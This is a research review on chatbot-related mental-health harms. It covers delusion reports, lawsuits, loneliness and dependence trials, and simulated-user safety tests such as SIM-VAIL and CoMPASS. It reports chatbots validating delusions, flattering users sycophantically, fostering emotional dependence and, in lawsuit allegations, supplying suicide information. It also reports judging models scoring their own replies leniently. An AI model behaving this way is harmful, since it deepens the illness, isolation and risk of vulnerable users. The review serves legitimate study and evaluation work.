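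The researchers' definition of potential harm was also broad. A patient could count if a chatbot featured in their delusion, even if the chatbot had never agreed with it, or if they had asked about suicide methods, whatever the chatbot replied. The records can't show what would have happened to any of the 38 patients without a chatbot.

### The 185 reports to a support group

Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026) analysed more detailed accounts in *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*. The Human Line Project, a support group based in Montreal, had collected reports of harm through a form on its website between August 2025 and February 2026. The researchers removed duplicates and reports with too little detail, which left 95 accounts from people who said they had been harmed and 90 from relatives, partners, friends and others.

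Pairs of clinicians read each report and coded 102 of the 185 as describing delusional beliefs. More than half of these involved grandiose beliefs, and just over a third beliefs about persecution. Fifty of the 102 also described the chatbot validating the person's beliefs. Of all 185 reports, 57% mentioned social isolation, 33% the breakdown of a relationship and 17% the loss of a job, and four reports described a death by suicide.

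These figures describe people who had decided that a chatbot was to blame and then found a group for others like them. Nobody a chatbot had helped would have filled in the form. The researchers did not see the conversations, so the 50 cases of validation are what users and their families remembered. In the other 52, the chatbot may have agreed without anyone mentioning it. The form for relatives and friends did not ask about validation, but it did ask directly whether the person had called the AI conscious and whether they had become isolated, which probably helps explain why both were reported so often.

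The clinicians often disagreed about whether a report described a delusion. They gave the same rating 70.8% of the time, but some of that would happen by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this, so that 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The published kappa of 0.52, which the researchers call moderate, implies a chance agreement of about 39%, since (0.708 − 0.39) / (1 − 0.39) = 0.52. A third clinician settled the disagreements, but another team could easily have reached a noticeably different number from 102.

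Most of the 86 reports that dated the start of the harm placed it between April and September 2025. Morrin and colleagues note that in April 2025 OpenAI released its sycophantic update and gave ChatGPT a memory across conversations. They acknowledge that growing use of chatbots could also explain the timing. The survey could also explain it, because the form went online in August 2025 and people may be more likely to report something recent.

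The researchers present their findings as an early warning signal, not as an estimate of how common the harm is or proof that chatbots cause it. The study is most useful for describing what such harm looks like. Among the 64 people whose length of chatbot use was known, the median was 12 months, which suggests that short test conversations would miss much of the problem.

### Lawsuits over deaths

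Families have sued over several deaths, but their claims about the chatbots' role remain allegations. In August 2025, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI. They allege that ChatGPT gave him information about suicide and "pulled Adam deeper into a dark and hopeless place" (Los Angeles Times, 2025). OpenAI has pointed to his earlier mental health problems and a new medication. Seven more suits followed in November, four of them over suicides. The plaintiffs claim that OpenAI released GPT-4o despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic (Fortune, 2025). In December, the estate of Suzanne Adams, 83, whose son killed her and then himself, alleged that ChatGPT had intensified his paranoid delusions and helped direct them at her (Fortune, 2025).

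No court appears to have decided whether a chatbot caused any of these deaths. In February 2026, a San Francisco court coordinated 12 cases against OpenAI, and Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) put the number at 33 on 1 December. Some of these cases concern other kinds of harm. A central question is whether ChatGPT is a product, which would expose OpenAI to strict liability for defects, or a service, as OpenAI argues. In April 2026, a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a separate suit by the son's estate. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that the dispute was about whether the suit duplicated the state case, not what ChatGPT had done. Google and Character.AI, which offers chatbot characters, agreed in principle in January 2026 to settle several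 suits, including one over the death of 14-year-old Sewell Setzer. The filings contain no admission of liability, Fortune (2026) reported. In October, eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI. According to Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, they mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims about safety.

### People who say they were helped

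Even the researchers most concerned about chatbots don't dispute that many people benefit from them. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, by Morrin, Østergaard and others, describes many of chatbots' benefits, including companionship and mental health support, as real and increasingly visible. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* notes that the first systematic reviews and meta-analyses found potential for treatment. The trial of Therabot, a specialist chatbot, is one example, although most people who turn to a chatbot in distress use a general one.

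Users' own reports are weaker evidence of whether a chatbot helps. People found comfort in ELIZA, an early chatbot by the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum that picked out keywords and turned them into questions. Evidently, even a simple program can make people feel understood. Feeling better afterwards also keeps reassurance seeking going, so a user with OCD could sincerely report that a chatbot helps every day while the disorder gets worse. For someone who is lonely or upset but doesn't seek reassurance compulsively, the same comfort may be enough.

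### The dispute over cause

Researchers, families and companies disagree about whether chatbots create mental illness, worsen it, or attract people who are already becoming ill.

The argument that chatbots can cause mental illness relies mostly on people who seemed well before. In 45% of the Human Line Project reports, the clinicians coded a suspected first episode of a new mental illness, but this was one of the hardest things to judge (kappa 0.35). The overall figure of 32% for previous illness is also too low, because the form for relatives and friends did not ask about diagnoses. Among people reporting on themselves, 55% had a psychiatric diagnosis, although only 8% had a psychotic disorder. A first episode is also weak evidence that a chatbot caused the illness, since everyone who develops a psychotic illness has a first episode, whether or not they used a chatbot.

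Østergaard argues, more cautiously, that chatbots worsen delusions in people who have them or are prone to them. He proposed this in 2023, before most of the cases became known, and now says that enough is known to call chatbots risky for people with severe mental illness. *The Parallel Consultation* is stricter about the evidence. It notes that "AI-associated psychosis" is not an established diagnosis, and that the existing reports can suggest how a chatbot might cause or worsen psychosis but cannot establish that it does. The two positions are compatible, because a psychiatrist can reasonably advise patients to be careful before anyone has proved the danger.

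On the third view, heavy chatbot use is an early sign of illness. Someone who is becoming manic sleeps less, has more ideas and wants an audience for them. Someone who is becoming paranoid may stop confiding in friends. Both will probably spend more time with a chatbot, and when their families later find the messages, the chatbot looks like the cause. Some cases will also occur by coincidence. If one adult in 5,000 developed psychosis each year regardless of what they did, then 100,000 of the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week in early 2025 would develop it within a year. A few hundred reports are therefore compatible with chatbots causing no psychosis, and also with chatbots causing many cases that nobody reports.

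The strongest evidence against this view is conversations in which the chatbot seems to have introduced an idea, such as the girl's supernatural powers. But people with psychosis have long built delusions around radio, television and other technology, so a chatbot might influence what a delusion is about without affecting whether the person develops one. The girl's messages began three months before she reached hospital, but early signs of psychosis can also appear months before anyone recognises them, so the timing doesn't show whether the chatbot caused her psychosis.

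A single case may not show whether a chatbot caused a person's illness, worsened it or had no effect. Suppose a man who has slept badly for weeks turns to a chatbot because he can't stop thinking about his neighbours. It agrees that they are behaving strangely, and he becomes more certain. If his suspicion would otherwise have passed, the chatbot has in effect caused the illness. If it would have grown anyway, the chatbot may have made it worse or had no effect. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers need to compare similar people who get different replies. Østergaard has called for controlled experiments that vary how a chatbot behaves, as well as detailed interviews with patients.

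Developers can change how their chatbots respond before the answer is known. Even if chatbots mainly attract people who are becoming ill, many of those people are talking to one when treatment could still help, and a chatbot that simply agrees with them may delay that treatment.

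## Offering AI company to lonely people

*When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* defines loneliness as a perceived gap between the social connection people want and the connection they have. Companies sell companion apps such as Replika to fill that gap, and many people use general chatbots like ChatGPT for the same purpose.

There are two main hypotheses about how AI company affects lonely people. The relief hypothesis is that it makes them less lonely. The displacement hypothesis is that it replaces human contact, which would have helped them more.

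Suppose a man moves to a new city and chats with an AI companion most evenings. If he would otherwise have watched television, the conversation may well leave him less lonely. But loneliness also prompts people to phone an old friend or go to a running club where they know nobody. If the companion eases his loneliness every night, he may still know nobody a year later. Companions can therefore both relieve loneliness and displace human contact in the same person, because the relief comes within minutes and the displacement takes weeks or months to show.

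### Why short studies find relief

The best-known evidence that AI companions relieve loneliness comes from *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024). In one experiment, people answered three questions about loneliness before and after spending 15 minutes talking to a chatbot, talking to another person, watching YouTube or doing nothing. According to the review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), companions relieved loneliness more than YouTube did and about as much as a human stranger, largely because users felt heard. The relief was temporary, but it also appeared in a week-long study.

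An experiment like this can detect whether a chatbot relieves loneliness, but not whether it displaces human contact. Participants had already set aside 15 minutes for an online study, so the chatbot could only replace watching YouTube or doing nothing. At home, it might replace a phone call. Asking people how lonely they feel right after a pleasant conversation also partly measures their mood.

Elizabeth Dunn, a psychologist at the University of British Columbia, has found similar immediate benefits in her own studies. She points out in the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* that feeling good in the moment is easy to test but doesn't show that chatbots are good for people in the long term.

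### A month with a warmer or colder AI

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,028 adults broadly representative of the British population for their main trial and asked them to talk to an AI model for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. About 90% finished. In a separate trial, 1,506 people had a single session and answered questions again about a month later.

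In both trials, the researchers randomly assigned how strongly the model sought a relationship with the user. They also assigned half the participants to talk about emotional and personal matters and the other half to debate UK policy. They gave half of all participants a model that remembered earlier conversations, but memory made little difference to the results.

To control how strongly the model sought a relationship, the researchers used a steering vector. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers, called activations. A steering vector is another list of numbers, which researchers add to the activations to push the model's behaviour in a chosen direction:

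new activations = old activations + λ × steering vector

Kirk and colleagues trained their vector on pairs of replies, one that sought a relationship with the user and one that avoided it. Relationship-seeking replies joked, claimed feelings and life experience, and showed an interest in getting closer to the user. The number λ sets how strongly the model seeks a relationship. The trials used five values, from −1 (cold and formal) to +1 (very warm), with 0 leaving the model unchanged. The researchers estimated that the median model released in 2025 behaved like one set to about 0.3.

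A written instruction to be warm or cold would have been simpler, but users can persuade a model to abandon it. When simulated users asked for a different style midway through a conversation, models with written instructions changed a lot, while the steered model barely changed. However, raising the steering strength λ made the model much more sycophantic as well as warmer, so flattery and agreement may explain some of the results.

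### Liking less and wanting more

Addiction researchers distinguish liking something (the pleasure it gives) from wanting it (the drive to have it again). The two usually rise and fall together, but a gambler can feel driven to play long after it has stopped being fun. Kirk and colleagues measured liking by asking people after every session to rate how likeable and engaging the AI was, from 0 to 100. To measure wanting, they mainly asked people each week how sad they felt that the week's conversations were over.

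In the first session, people found the relationship-seeking models 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, as people tired of the relationship-seeking models and slowly came to like the others. On average, they did not find the relationship-seeking models any more helpful.

Participants grew more attached to the AI over the same month. Their sadness at parting from it was 6 points higher with the relationship-seeking models. This sadness rose by about 2 points a week across all the models, and slightly faster with the relationship-seeking ones. Most of the rise came in the final week, when participants were about to lose access, so some of it may be an ordinary reaction to the end of a routine. People who had used a relationship-seeking model were about 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future,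 even though they had come to feel less understood by the AI.

Liking and attachment both peaked at a moderate warmth setting of 0.5, and people liked the warmest model less. Developers therefore can't assume that only an effusive companion creates attachment. The typical model of 2025 was already closer to that peak than to neutral.

The researchers also looked at each person's trend over the month. In 23% of participants, liking fell while wanting rose, which they treat as a sign of dependency. The number needed to harm for this pattern was 23 when they compared relationship-seeking models with relationship-avoiding ones, and also 23 when they compared emotional with political talk. For people who had both a relationship-seeking model and emotional talk, compared with people who had neither, it was 11. Together with the published odds ratio of 1.70, that implies the pattern appeared in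 about 27% of people with both exposures and 18% of people with neither:

1 / (0.27 − 0.18) = 1 / 0.09 ≈ 11

This calculation counts people as harmed if their liking fell while their sadness rose, however slight the changes. They need not have become lonelier or been unable to stop. The comparison group also talked to an AI, a cold one that debated policy. A buyer therefore can't use the figure to estimate how many people who would have been fine without a companion would become dependent on one.

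### Opportunity cost or direct harm

Participants filled in questionnaires on depression, anxiety, wellbeing, loneliness and social connection before and after the month. The researchers combined the answers into an emotional health score and a social health score, with most of the loneliness questions counted in the second. Relationship-seeking models had no detectable effect on either score. The estimates were 0.00 standard deviations for emotional health (confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05) and 0.04 for social health (−0.02 to 0.10), so any average effect is likely to be small. People felt slightly better straight after talking to a warm model, consistent with the short studies, but this benefit faded over the month.

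The topic of conversation made a very small difference. After a month of emotional conversations, emotional health was 0.06 standard deviations lower than after a month of political ones (interval 0.01 to 0.11). The average person in the emotional group had worse emotional health than about 52% of the political group, compared with 50% if the topic had no effect.

To find out whether emotional talk did harm or political talk did good, Kirk and colleagues compared both groups with the people who had only a single session. Those who talked about emotions for a month ended up in about the same emotional health as people who had talked about them once (0.01 higher, interval −0.04 to 0.07), while those who debated policy for a month ended up 0.09 higher. The researchers therefore think emotional talk may have taken up time in which another kind of conversation would have helped, rather than doing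 direct harm.

That interpretation relies on the one comparison that was not randomised. Participants were randomly assigned to talk about emotions or politics, but not to the month-long or single-session trial. Everyone came from the same recruitment pool, but people who sign up for a month of daily tasks may differ from people who sign up for a single session. If the month-long group would have finished 0.05 higher than the single-session group whatever they talked about, then political talk helped by only 0.04 and emotional talk did 0.04 of harm. The gap between the topics would be just as large, but part of it would be direct harm rather than a missed benefit.

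Few lonely people choose between an AI companion and a debate about UK policy, so the size of this particular loss matters less than the principle that what someone gives up by spending an evening with a companion depends on what they would have done instead.

### A chatbot against a fellow student

*Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a UBC trial of an alternative to chatbots that a university could offer. Ruo-Ning Li, Dunn and colleagues randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to one of three daily activities for two weeks. Some texted a randomly chosen fellow student, some texted "Sam", a chatbot designed to behave like an ideal supportive friend, and the rest wrote one sentence in a journal.

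404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* reports that only the students who texted another student became less lonely, by around 9%. The chatbot, Sam, reduced negative mood more than keeping a journal did, but it was no better at reducing loneliness. A developer who measured only mood after each chat would have concluded that Sam worked.

Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did, but students were more likely to return empathy to a person. Li suggests that people feel less lonely when they can give support as well as receive it. There are also simpler explanations. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* notes that the human pairs had first met briefly in person, and that it is unclear whether Sam remembered earlier conversations. A fellow student might also become a friend, which makes the first message more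 worthwhile.

The UBC researchers stress that their trial does not show that chatbots make people lonelier. They also note that students are surrounded by potential friends, so a chatbot might do more for someone isolated, such as a housebound elderly person.

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) likewise found no effect on loneliness or social health when people were assigned to use Replika or play word games for 21 days. The main exception among the longer trials is the trial of Flourish, the coaching app described earlier. Loneliness fell faster among its users, but this may have been because the app encouraged them to see other people rather than because the AI kept them company.

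### Lonelier people use companions more

Surveys often find that heavy users of AI companions are lonelier than other people. This would happen even if the companions had no effect, because lonely people have more reason to use them. Researchers call this reverse causation.

A survey could make an AI companion look harmful even if it reduces loneliness. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 adults are lonely, and that 30% of the lonely adults and 10% of the others use a companion. The users are then 60 lonely people and 80 others, so 43% of them are lonely. Among the 860 non-users, 140 are lonely, or 16%. If the companion then cures a third of its lonely users, 40 of the 140 users are still lonely. That is 29%, nearly twice the rate among non-users.

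*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT by text or voice, and for different kinds of conversation. The assigned conditions had no significant effect on outcomes such as loneliness. The trial's most quoted result is that people who used ChatGPT for longer each day tended to be lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable by the end. But participants chose how long to use it, so this result doesn't show that longer use caused these outcomes.

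The researchers randomised the type of use but not the amount, so heavier use may not have caused the loneliness. Someone having a bad month, for example, may both feel lonelier and talk to ChatGPT more. MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI Study Finds Links Between ChatGPT Use and Loneliness* reports that Fang herself warned against concluding that more use necessarily does harm.

Following people over time lets researchers see whether emotional isolation or social chatbot use changed first. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026) followed more than 2,000 adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia. Participants reported up to four times, at four-month intervals, how emotionally isolated they felt and how often they used chatbots socially, for example to chat regularly or ask for advice on life decisions.

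Loneliness and chatbot use seemed to reinforce each other. People who felt more isolated tended to use chatbots more four months later, and people who used chatbots more tended to feel more isolated later.

The evidence for the second half of the loop, in which chatbot use leads to more loneliness, is weaker. Chatbot use predicted greater loneliness when Folk and Dunn measured it with a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader measure of social connection, less connected people again went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use did not predict a significant fall in connection. Dunn's explanation is that the broader measure reflects a more stable view of one's life, which a few months of chatbot use would hardly alter. The result for isolation may also have been a fluke, since the analyses were exploratory.

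Timing can't rule out other causes. The researchers accounted for events such as breakups and house moves, but someone slowly drifting away from their friends might start using a chatbot before they notice how isolated they have become. Also, only 979 of the 2,149 participants completed all four surveys (Hedrih, 2026, *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*).

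Some surveys suggest that AI companions help lonely people. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* cites a large study of Japanese adults in which companion users reported higher wellbeing, and the link was strongest among the loneliest. Reverse causation can't easily explain that result, because it would normally make users appear worse off. But lonely people who have the energy to try a new app may already be doing better than those who don't.

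### Whether AI use reduces human contact

If AI companions displace human contact, people who use them more should spend less time with other people and feel worse as a result. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this by surveying 1,182 Character.AI users and reaching 439 of them again about a year later. At the follow-up, people who used chatbots more intensively spent less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower wellbeing.

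To estimate how much of the link runs through human contact, researchers multiply the two associations. Both are in standard deviations:

−0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.02

Users whose chatbot use was one standard deviation more intensive would have wellbeing about 0.02 standard deviations lower because of reduced contact with people. That effect is very small, and it is unclear which change came first, because Zhang and colleagues measured chatbot use, human contact and wellbeing in the same follow-up survey. A user who turned to Character.AI after falling out with friends would give the same answers as one who saw friends less because of the chatbot. Nearly two thirds of the original users did not take part in the follow-up, and they may have fared differently.

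A randomised trial gives better evidence that AI can displace human contact, although it was not about AI companions. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. About 84% used ChatGPT mostly for productivity. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, who also met more people in person. Time spent socialising did not differ significantly overall, but the gap between the groups widened over the two weeks.

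Some participants said that, without AI, they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues for help they would normally have got from it, such as recipes or ideas for work. If asking a chatbot for this kind of help can reduce contact with other people, confiding in one could presumably reduce it more. But people who use AI for company may have fewer others to turn to without it, so the result might not apply to them.

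The trial has other limits. Participants knew which group they were in and may have made an effort to be sociable. More people finished in the two-week group (86%) than in the one-day group (74%). Only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week could take part, which probably left out the most attached users. In a survey two weeks after the trial, when people could use AI again, the difference in loneliness was still there (0.16), but only 442 people answered.

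AI might also worsen loneliness without reducing the time people spend with others. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week trial with 1,364 Americans that compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one that presented several points of view. Users of the sycophantic chatbot spent as much time with other people as users of the neutral one, but found it slightly less satisfying (5.51 against 5.70 on a 7-point scale). They felt almost as well understood by the chatbot as by the people in their lives.

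In a separate experiment, people who had a single conversation with the sycophantic chatbot about a personal problem felt less need to discuss it further and expected it to take more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand. This is a plausible first step towards replacing human company with a chatbot, but three weeks may be too short for it to change how people spend their time.

AI can also lead people towards human contact. In an experiment described by the Association for Psychological Science, Dunn and colleagues asked people to think of a difficult conversation they needed to have. Those who prepared for it with an AI were more likely to have it than those who used the AI for something unrelated.

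### What an assessor should measure

Mood after a chat is easy to record, but it can be a misleading measure of whether a chatbot relieves loneliness. It would have favoured the chatbot in the UBC trial and the warm models in the trial by Kirk and colleagues, though neither reduced loneliness. Asking users whether they feel close to their companion has a similar weakness. In *Self-Expansion Through AI*, Sahandi and Banks (2026) sorted 467 users by the depth of their relationship with an AI. Those with deeper relationships felt much more cared for and connected, but depth was only weakly linked to loneliness.

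An assessor should measure loneliness itself with a standard questionnaire, before people start using the AI companion and again after several weeks, and compare the change with that in a control group. The assessor should also ask how many hours people spent with others in the past week and how satisfying that time was. Measuring both loneliness and hours is more informative than measuring either alone.

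| Loneliness, compared with the control arm | Hours with other people | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Lower | Same or more | The companion relieves loneliness |
| Lower | Fewer | The companion is replacing people, and the relief may depend on continued use |
| Same | Same | The companion does nothing for loneliness and may have an opportunity cost |
| Same or higher | Fewer | Displacement may be cancelling or outweighing the relief |

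Distress when users stop talking to an AI companion needs a separate test, because a companion can relieve loneliness and still be hard to give up. Some users grieve when a company changes or withdraws their companion, and in the trial by Kirk and colleagues, sadness increased as the end approached. An assessor could ask a randomly chosen half of a group of established users to pause for two weeks, with support available, and question everyone every few days. If loneliness rises briefly and then falls below the level among people who kept the companion, the companion was probably displacing something that relieved loneliness better. If loneliness rises and stays high, the companion was probably providing relief, or the human contact it displaced has not come back.

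Several weeks may be too short to detect dependence. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (Suh, Hadley and Saha, 2026) followed up 114 people from an experiment in which self-reported dependence had not risen over five weeks. A year later, people who had started with stronger motives for using AI, including escaping stress and relieving loneliness, reported more trouble controlling their use, especially if they used it to manage their feelings. Nobody had measured problematic use at the start, so some of them may already have had this trouble. An assessor can address this by asking about problematic use in the first survey and again after six months or a year.

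The participants should also be lonely. Kirk and colleagues studied the general population, and Li and Dunn studied new students. Dunn says nobody yet knows whether chatbots help severely lonely people. These people may benefit most from a companion, but they may also have the fewest other people to notice if it makes things worse.

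## Testing a chatbot on simulated users before release

Developers can test a chatbot for many of these harms before anyone vulnerable uses it by having it talk to simulated users, which are language models instructed to play people with a given vulnerability. A bad reply hurts nobody, and developers can repeat the test after every update. The tests show how the chatbot behaves under pressure, but not how the same conversation would affect a person.

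### The procedure

*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes SIM-VAIL, one of the most thorough tests of this kind. It tests for conversations in which apparently supportive replies reinforce the loop that maintains a simulated user's condition. The procedure has seven steps.

1. Choose the vulnerabilities and intents. An intent is what the user wants from the chatbot. SIM-VAIL has five vulnerabilities: depression, psychosis, mania, OCD and insecure attachment (a strong fear of abandonment). Its six intents are to have a belief confirmed, get reassurance, depend on the chatbot, play down symptoms, get support for a risky action, and glorify an extreme state.
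2. Write a profile for each pairing. Three psychiatrists wrote the 30 profiles. One describes a depressed user who has been cancelling plans and skipping therapy, and who wants to hear that this is wise. The profiles forbid direct requests for instructions on self-harm, violence or crime, which most chatbots would recognise easily.
3. Let a model play the user. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played all the users, and its instructions were to stay in character while trying to draw out an unsafe reply. It stopped when it judged that it had succeeded, or after 10 turns. A turn is one message and the reply to it.
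4. Repeat each conversation, because a chatbot can answer the same message differently each time. The researchers ran each profile three times with each of nine chatbots.
5. Score the replies with a judging model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored single turns and Claude Opus 4.5 scored whole conversations, from 1 to 10, on 13 dimensions of mental health risk. These included reinforcing harmful beliefs and encouraging dependence.
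6. Have clinicians rate a sample without seeing the judging model's scores.
7. Add healthy simulated users with the same intents. If the chatbot flatters everyone, it will score about as badly with them as with the vulnerable users.

The number of conversations with vulnerable users is:

5 vulnerabilities × 6 intents × 9 chatbots × 3 repeats = 810

The chatbots' replies to healthy users were significantly less concerning, so the risk depended on the user's vulnerability. Including healthy users can also expose excessive caution, because a chatbot that sent everyone to a crisis line would look very safe if every simulated user were in crisis.

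### What SIM-VAIL found

Replies were most concerning for users with psychosis and mania and least concerning for those with OCD. They were also most concerning when users glorified an extreme state, depended on the chatbot or sought support for a risky action, and least concerning when users sought reassurance.

The low scores for OCD and reassurance don't necessarily mean that chatbots are safe for people with OCD. Reassurance harms them mainly through repetition over days or weeks, and a ten-turn conversation can include little of that repetition. A referee quoted in the *Peer Review File* (2026) noted that people who don't understand OCD usually offer reassurance too, and asked whether AI should have to do better. Weilnhammer and colleagues think it should, because chatbots are always available and often seem authoritative. A developer has to decide this before writing the scoring instructions.

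Risk rose as conversations went on, most steeply for mania and psychosis. Some of the rise probably comes from the test itself, because the simulated user kept pressing for an unsafe reply. Most conversations also stopped before the tenth turn, which could have distorted the pattern. But when the researchers extended those conversations to ten turns, the average score for a conversation rose by only 0.23 points.

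Newer chatbots generally scored better than older ones from the same company, except for xAI's Grok models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest average for concerning behaviour (1.02), followed by GPT-5 (3.02), and Grok 4 had the highest. Claude Sonnet 4.5 may have had an advantage because it also played the users and its maker, Anthropic, made the judging model. When GPT-5 played the users and did the judging instead, Claude's score rose to 1.9. That is still lower than any other chatbot's score, but the other scores come from the original test.

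In a separate check, each of four models rated its own replies as less concerning than other models did, by 0.9 points on average. A developer should therefore avoid using a model to judge its own replies.

### Stepping in early

Another referee pointed out that risk might rise because the chatbot gets worse whatever the user writes, not because the chatbot and the user make each other worse. In response, the researchers took 518 conversations and found the first reply in each that scored at least 7 for concerning behaviour.

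In one experiment, the researchers replaced the user's preceding message with a calmer version, and the chatbot's new reply was much less concerning. In the other, they replaced the chatbot's own reply with a safer one and continued the conversation. The chatbot's next reply was also less concerning than in an unaltered copy of the conversation. The difference lasted for all five turns they followed and did not fade significantly.

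The lasting effect was small, about 0.4 points on the 10-point scale, and nobody knows whether it would persist into a sixth turn or a new conversation the next day. The chatbot may also have just continued in the safer tone of its earlier messages, since its replies depend on the whole conversation so far, so the effect doesn't show that the simulated user calmed down. Still, the result suggests that developers should look for the first bad reply as well as the worst one.

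### How far to trust a judging model

To check the scores, 27 doctors rated 375 of the exchanges. The judging model's scores correlated with a doctor's at r = 0.49, where 1 is a perfect correlation. The scores of two doctors who rated the same exchange correlated at only 0.41. The model's scores therefore agreed with a doctor's at least as well as another doctor's did, though this is a low standard.

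Disagreement between doctors also limits how well any judge can do. If two doctors correlate at 0.41, even a judge that perfectly captured their shared view would correlate with a single doctor at only √0.41, or 0.64. Dividing the observed figure by this limit gives a rough estimate of how closely the judging model follows the shared view:

0.49 / 0.64 ≈ 0.77

This assumes that doctors' errors are unrelated to each other and to the model's. If so, the average over many conversations can be informative, because random errors tend to cancel out. The score for a single exchange is much less reliable, so someone should read the exchange before acting on its score.

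Averaging does not remove errors that the model and the doctors share. If both rate endless reassurance as harmless, they will agree and both be wrong. None of the ten doctors who gave a specialty was a psychiatrist. A psychiatrist on the research team, who rated whole conversations, agreed more closely with the judging model (0.73 on a related measure), but had helped design the test.

Clinicians agree more when they have specific questions to answer. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, 2026) reports on VERA-MH, a test of how chatbots respond to suicide risk. Six experienced mental health clinicians filled in a detailed form with questions such as whether the chatbot had checked if the user was having suicidal thoughts. Their agreement was 0.77 on a scale where 0 is chance, and a judging model's agreement with their consensus was 0.81. These figures can't be compared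 directly with SIM-VAIL's correlations. The four judging models still missed 15% to 23% of the clinicians' ratings of high potential for harm.

A high correlation between two judging models can also be misleading. *CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026) tested whether eight chatbots encourage emotional attachment. A language model played four characters, such as a recently widowed retiree. In different conversations, the character gradually treated the chatbot as a person, bonded with it, depended on it, or did all three. In control conversations, the same character did none of these. Two judging models, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2, scored every chatbot reply in the 800 conversations from 0 (keeps a boundary) to 3 (actively encourages the behaviour).

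The two judges' overall scores correlated at 0.80. But Claude scored 52% of replies at 0 and GPT-5.2 only 9%, so GPT-5.2's average was about 1.2 even in the control conversations. That left less room for scores to rise under pressure. The judges disagreed about the significance of 10 of the 24 comparisons between a kind of pressure and the control condition, and in 7 they disagreed about whether the pressure had raised or lowered the score. With all three kinds of pressure together, six of the eight chatbots encouraged attachment significantly more than in the control condition by Claude's scores, but only four did by GPT-5.2's.

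The judges agreed almost completely on how the chatbots ranked (0.98). Claude Haiku 4.5 encouraged attachment least and an older Grok model most. Large and small models from the same company scored similarly, which suggests that training matters more than size. The judges differed on the size of the gap between Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Grok model, which one put at sevenfold and the other at 2.4-fold. No human has rated these conversations, so nobody knows which judge is more accurate. A buyer can put some trust in a ranking that both judges share, but has less reason to trust a vendor's figure for the size of an improvement if it comes from only one judge.

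### Other ways to build the test

*EmoAgent* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) gave simulated users symptom questionnaires before and after each conversation. The users talked to four popular Character.AI characters, each in two conversational styles. Depression scores rose in 34% of conversations in one style and 45% in the other, and delusion scores rose in more than 90%.

These figures count any rise, even of one point, so they don't measure deterioration in the sense used here. Earlier research treats a rise of 5 points on the 27-point depression questionnaire as clinically meaningful. For most of the characters and styles reported, scores rose that much in at most 8% of conversations, but for a domineering chief executive in one style, they did so in 29%.

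A language model produced the symptom scores, so they may be no closer to a real outcome than a rating of the chatbot's replies. The depression questionnaire covers the past two weeks, so a real person's answers should hardly change after a short conversation. For the simulated user, the conversation was a key input, and a model may give bleaker answers after processing a bleak exchange. The researchers report no comparison with a harmless conversation, so it is unclear how much the scores would have risen anyway. The results also seem unstable. When the researchers later tested a safeguard on the chief executive in the same style, the rate without the safeguard was 9%, compared with 29% in the earlier test.

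TherapyProbe, the test by Chandra and colleagues described earlier, searches for ways a conversation can go wrong. At each turn, the simulated patient makes one of six moves, such as seeking validation, testing boundaries or revealing a crisis. A search algorithm selects the move, balancing new moves against ones that have led to failures. It found 67 distinct routes to failure in three chatbots, compared with 29 when moves were chosen at random. The search is useful for finding faults to fix, but the number of routes depends on how extensively the algorithm searches, so it doesn't measure how often the chatbots fail.

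TherapyProbe also sets rules for how replies affect its simulated patients. An empathic reply lowers their distress and a dismissive one raises it. TherapyProbe therefore fixes in advance how patients respond to empathy, which is one of the things a test with real people would need to measure.

Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions*, started from 18 reported cases of severe harm involving AI, including psychosis, anorexia and suicide. They varied the user's age, sex, income and circumstances to create 2,160 scenarios and tested four models on each. A judging model classed 37% of the replies as making further harm more likely.

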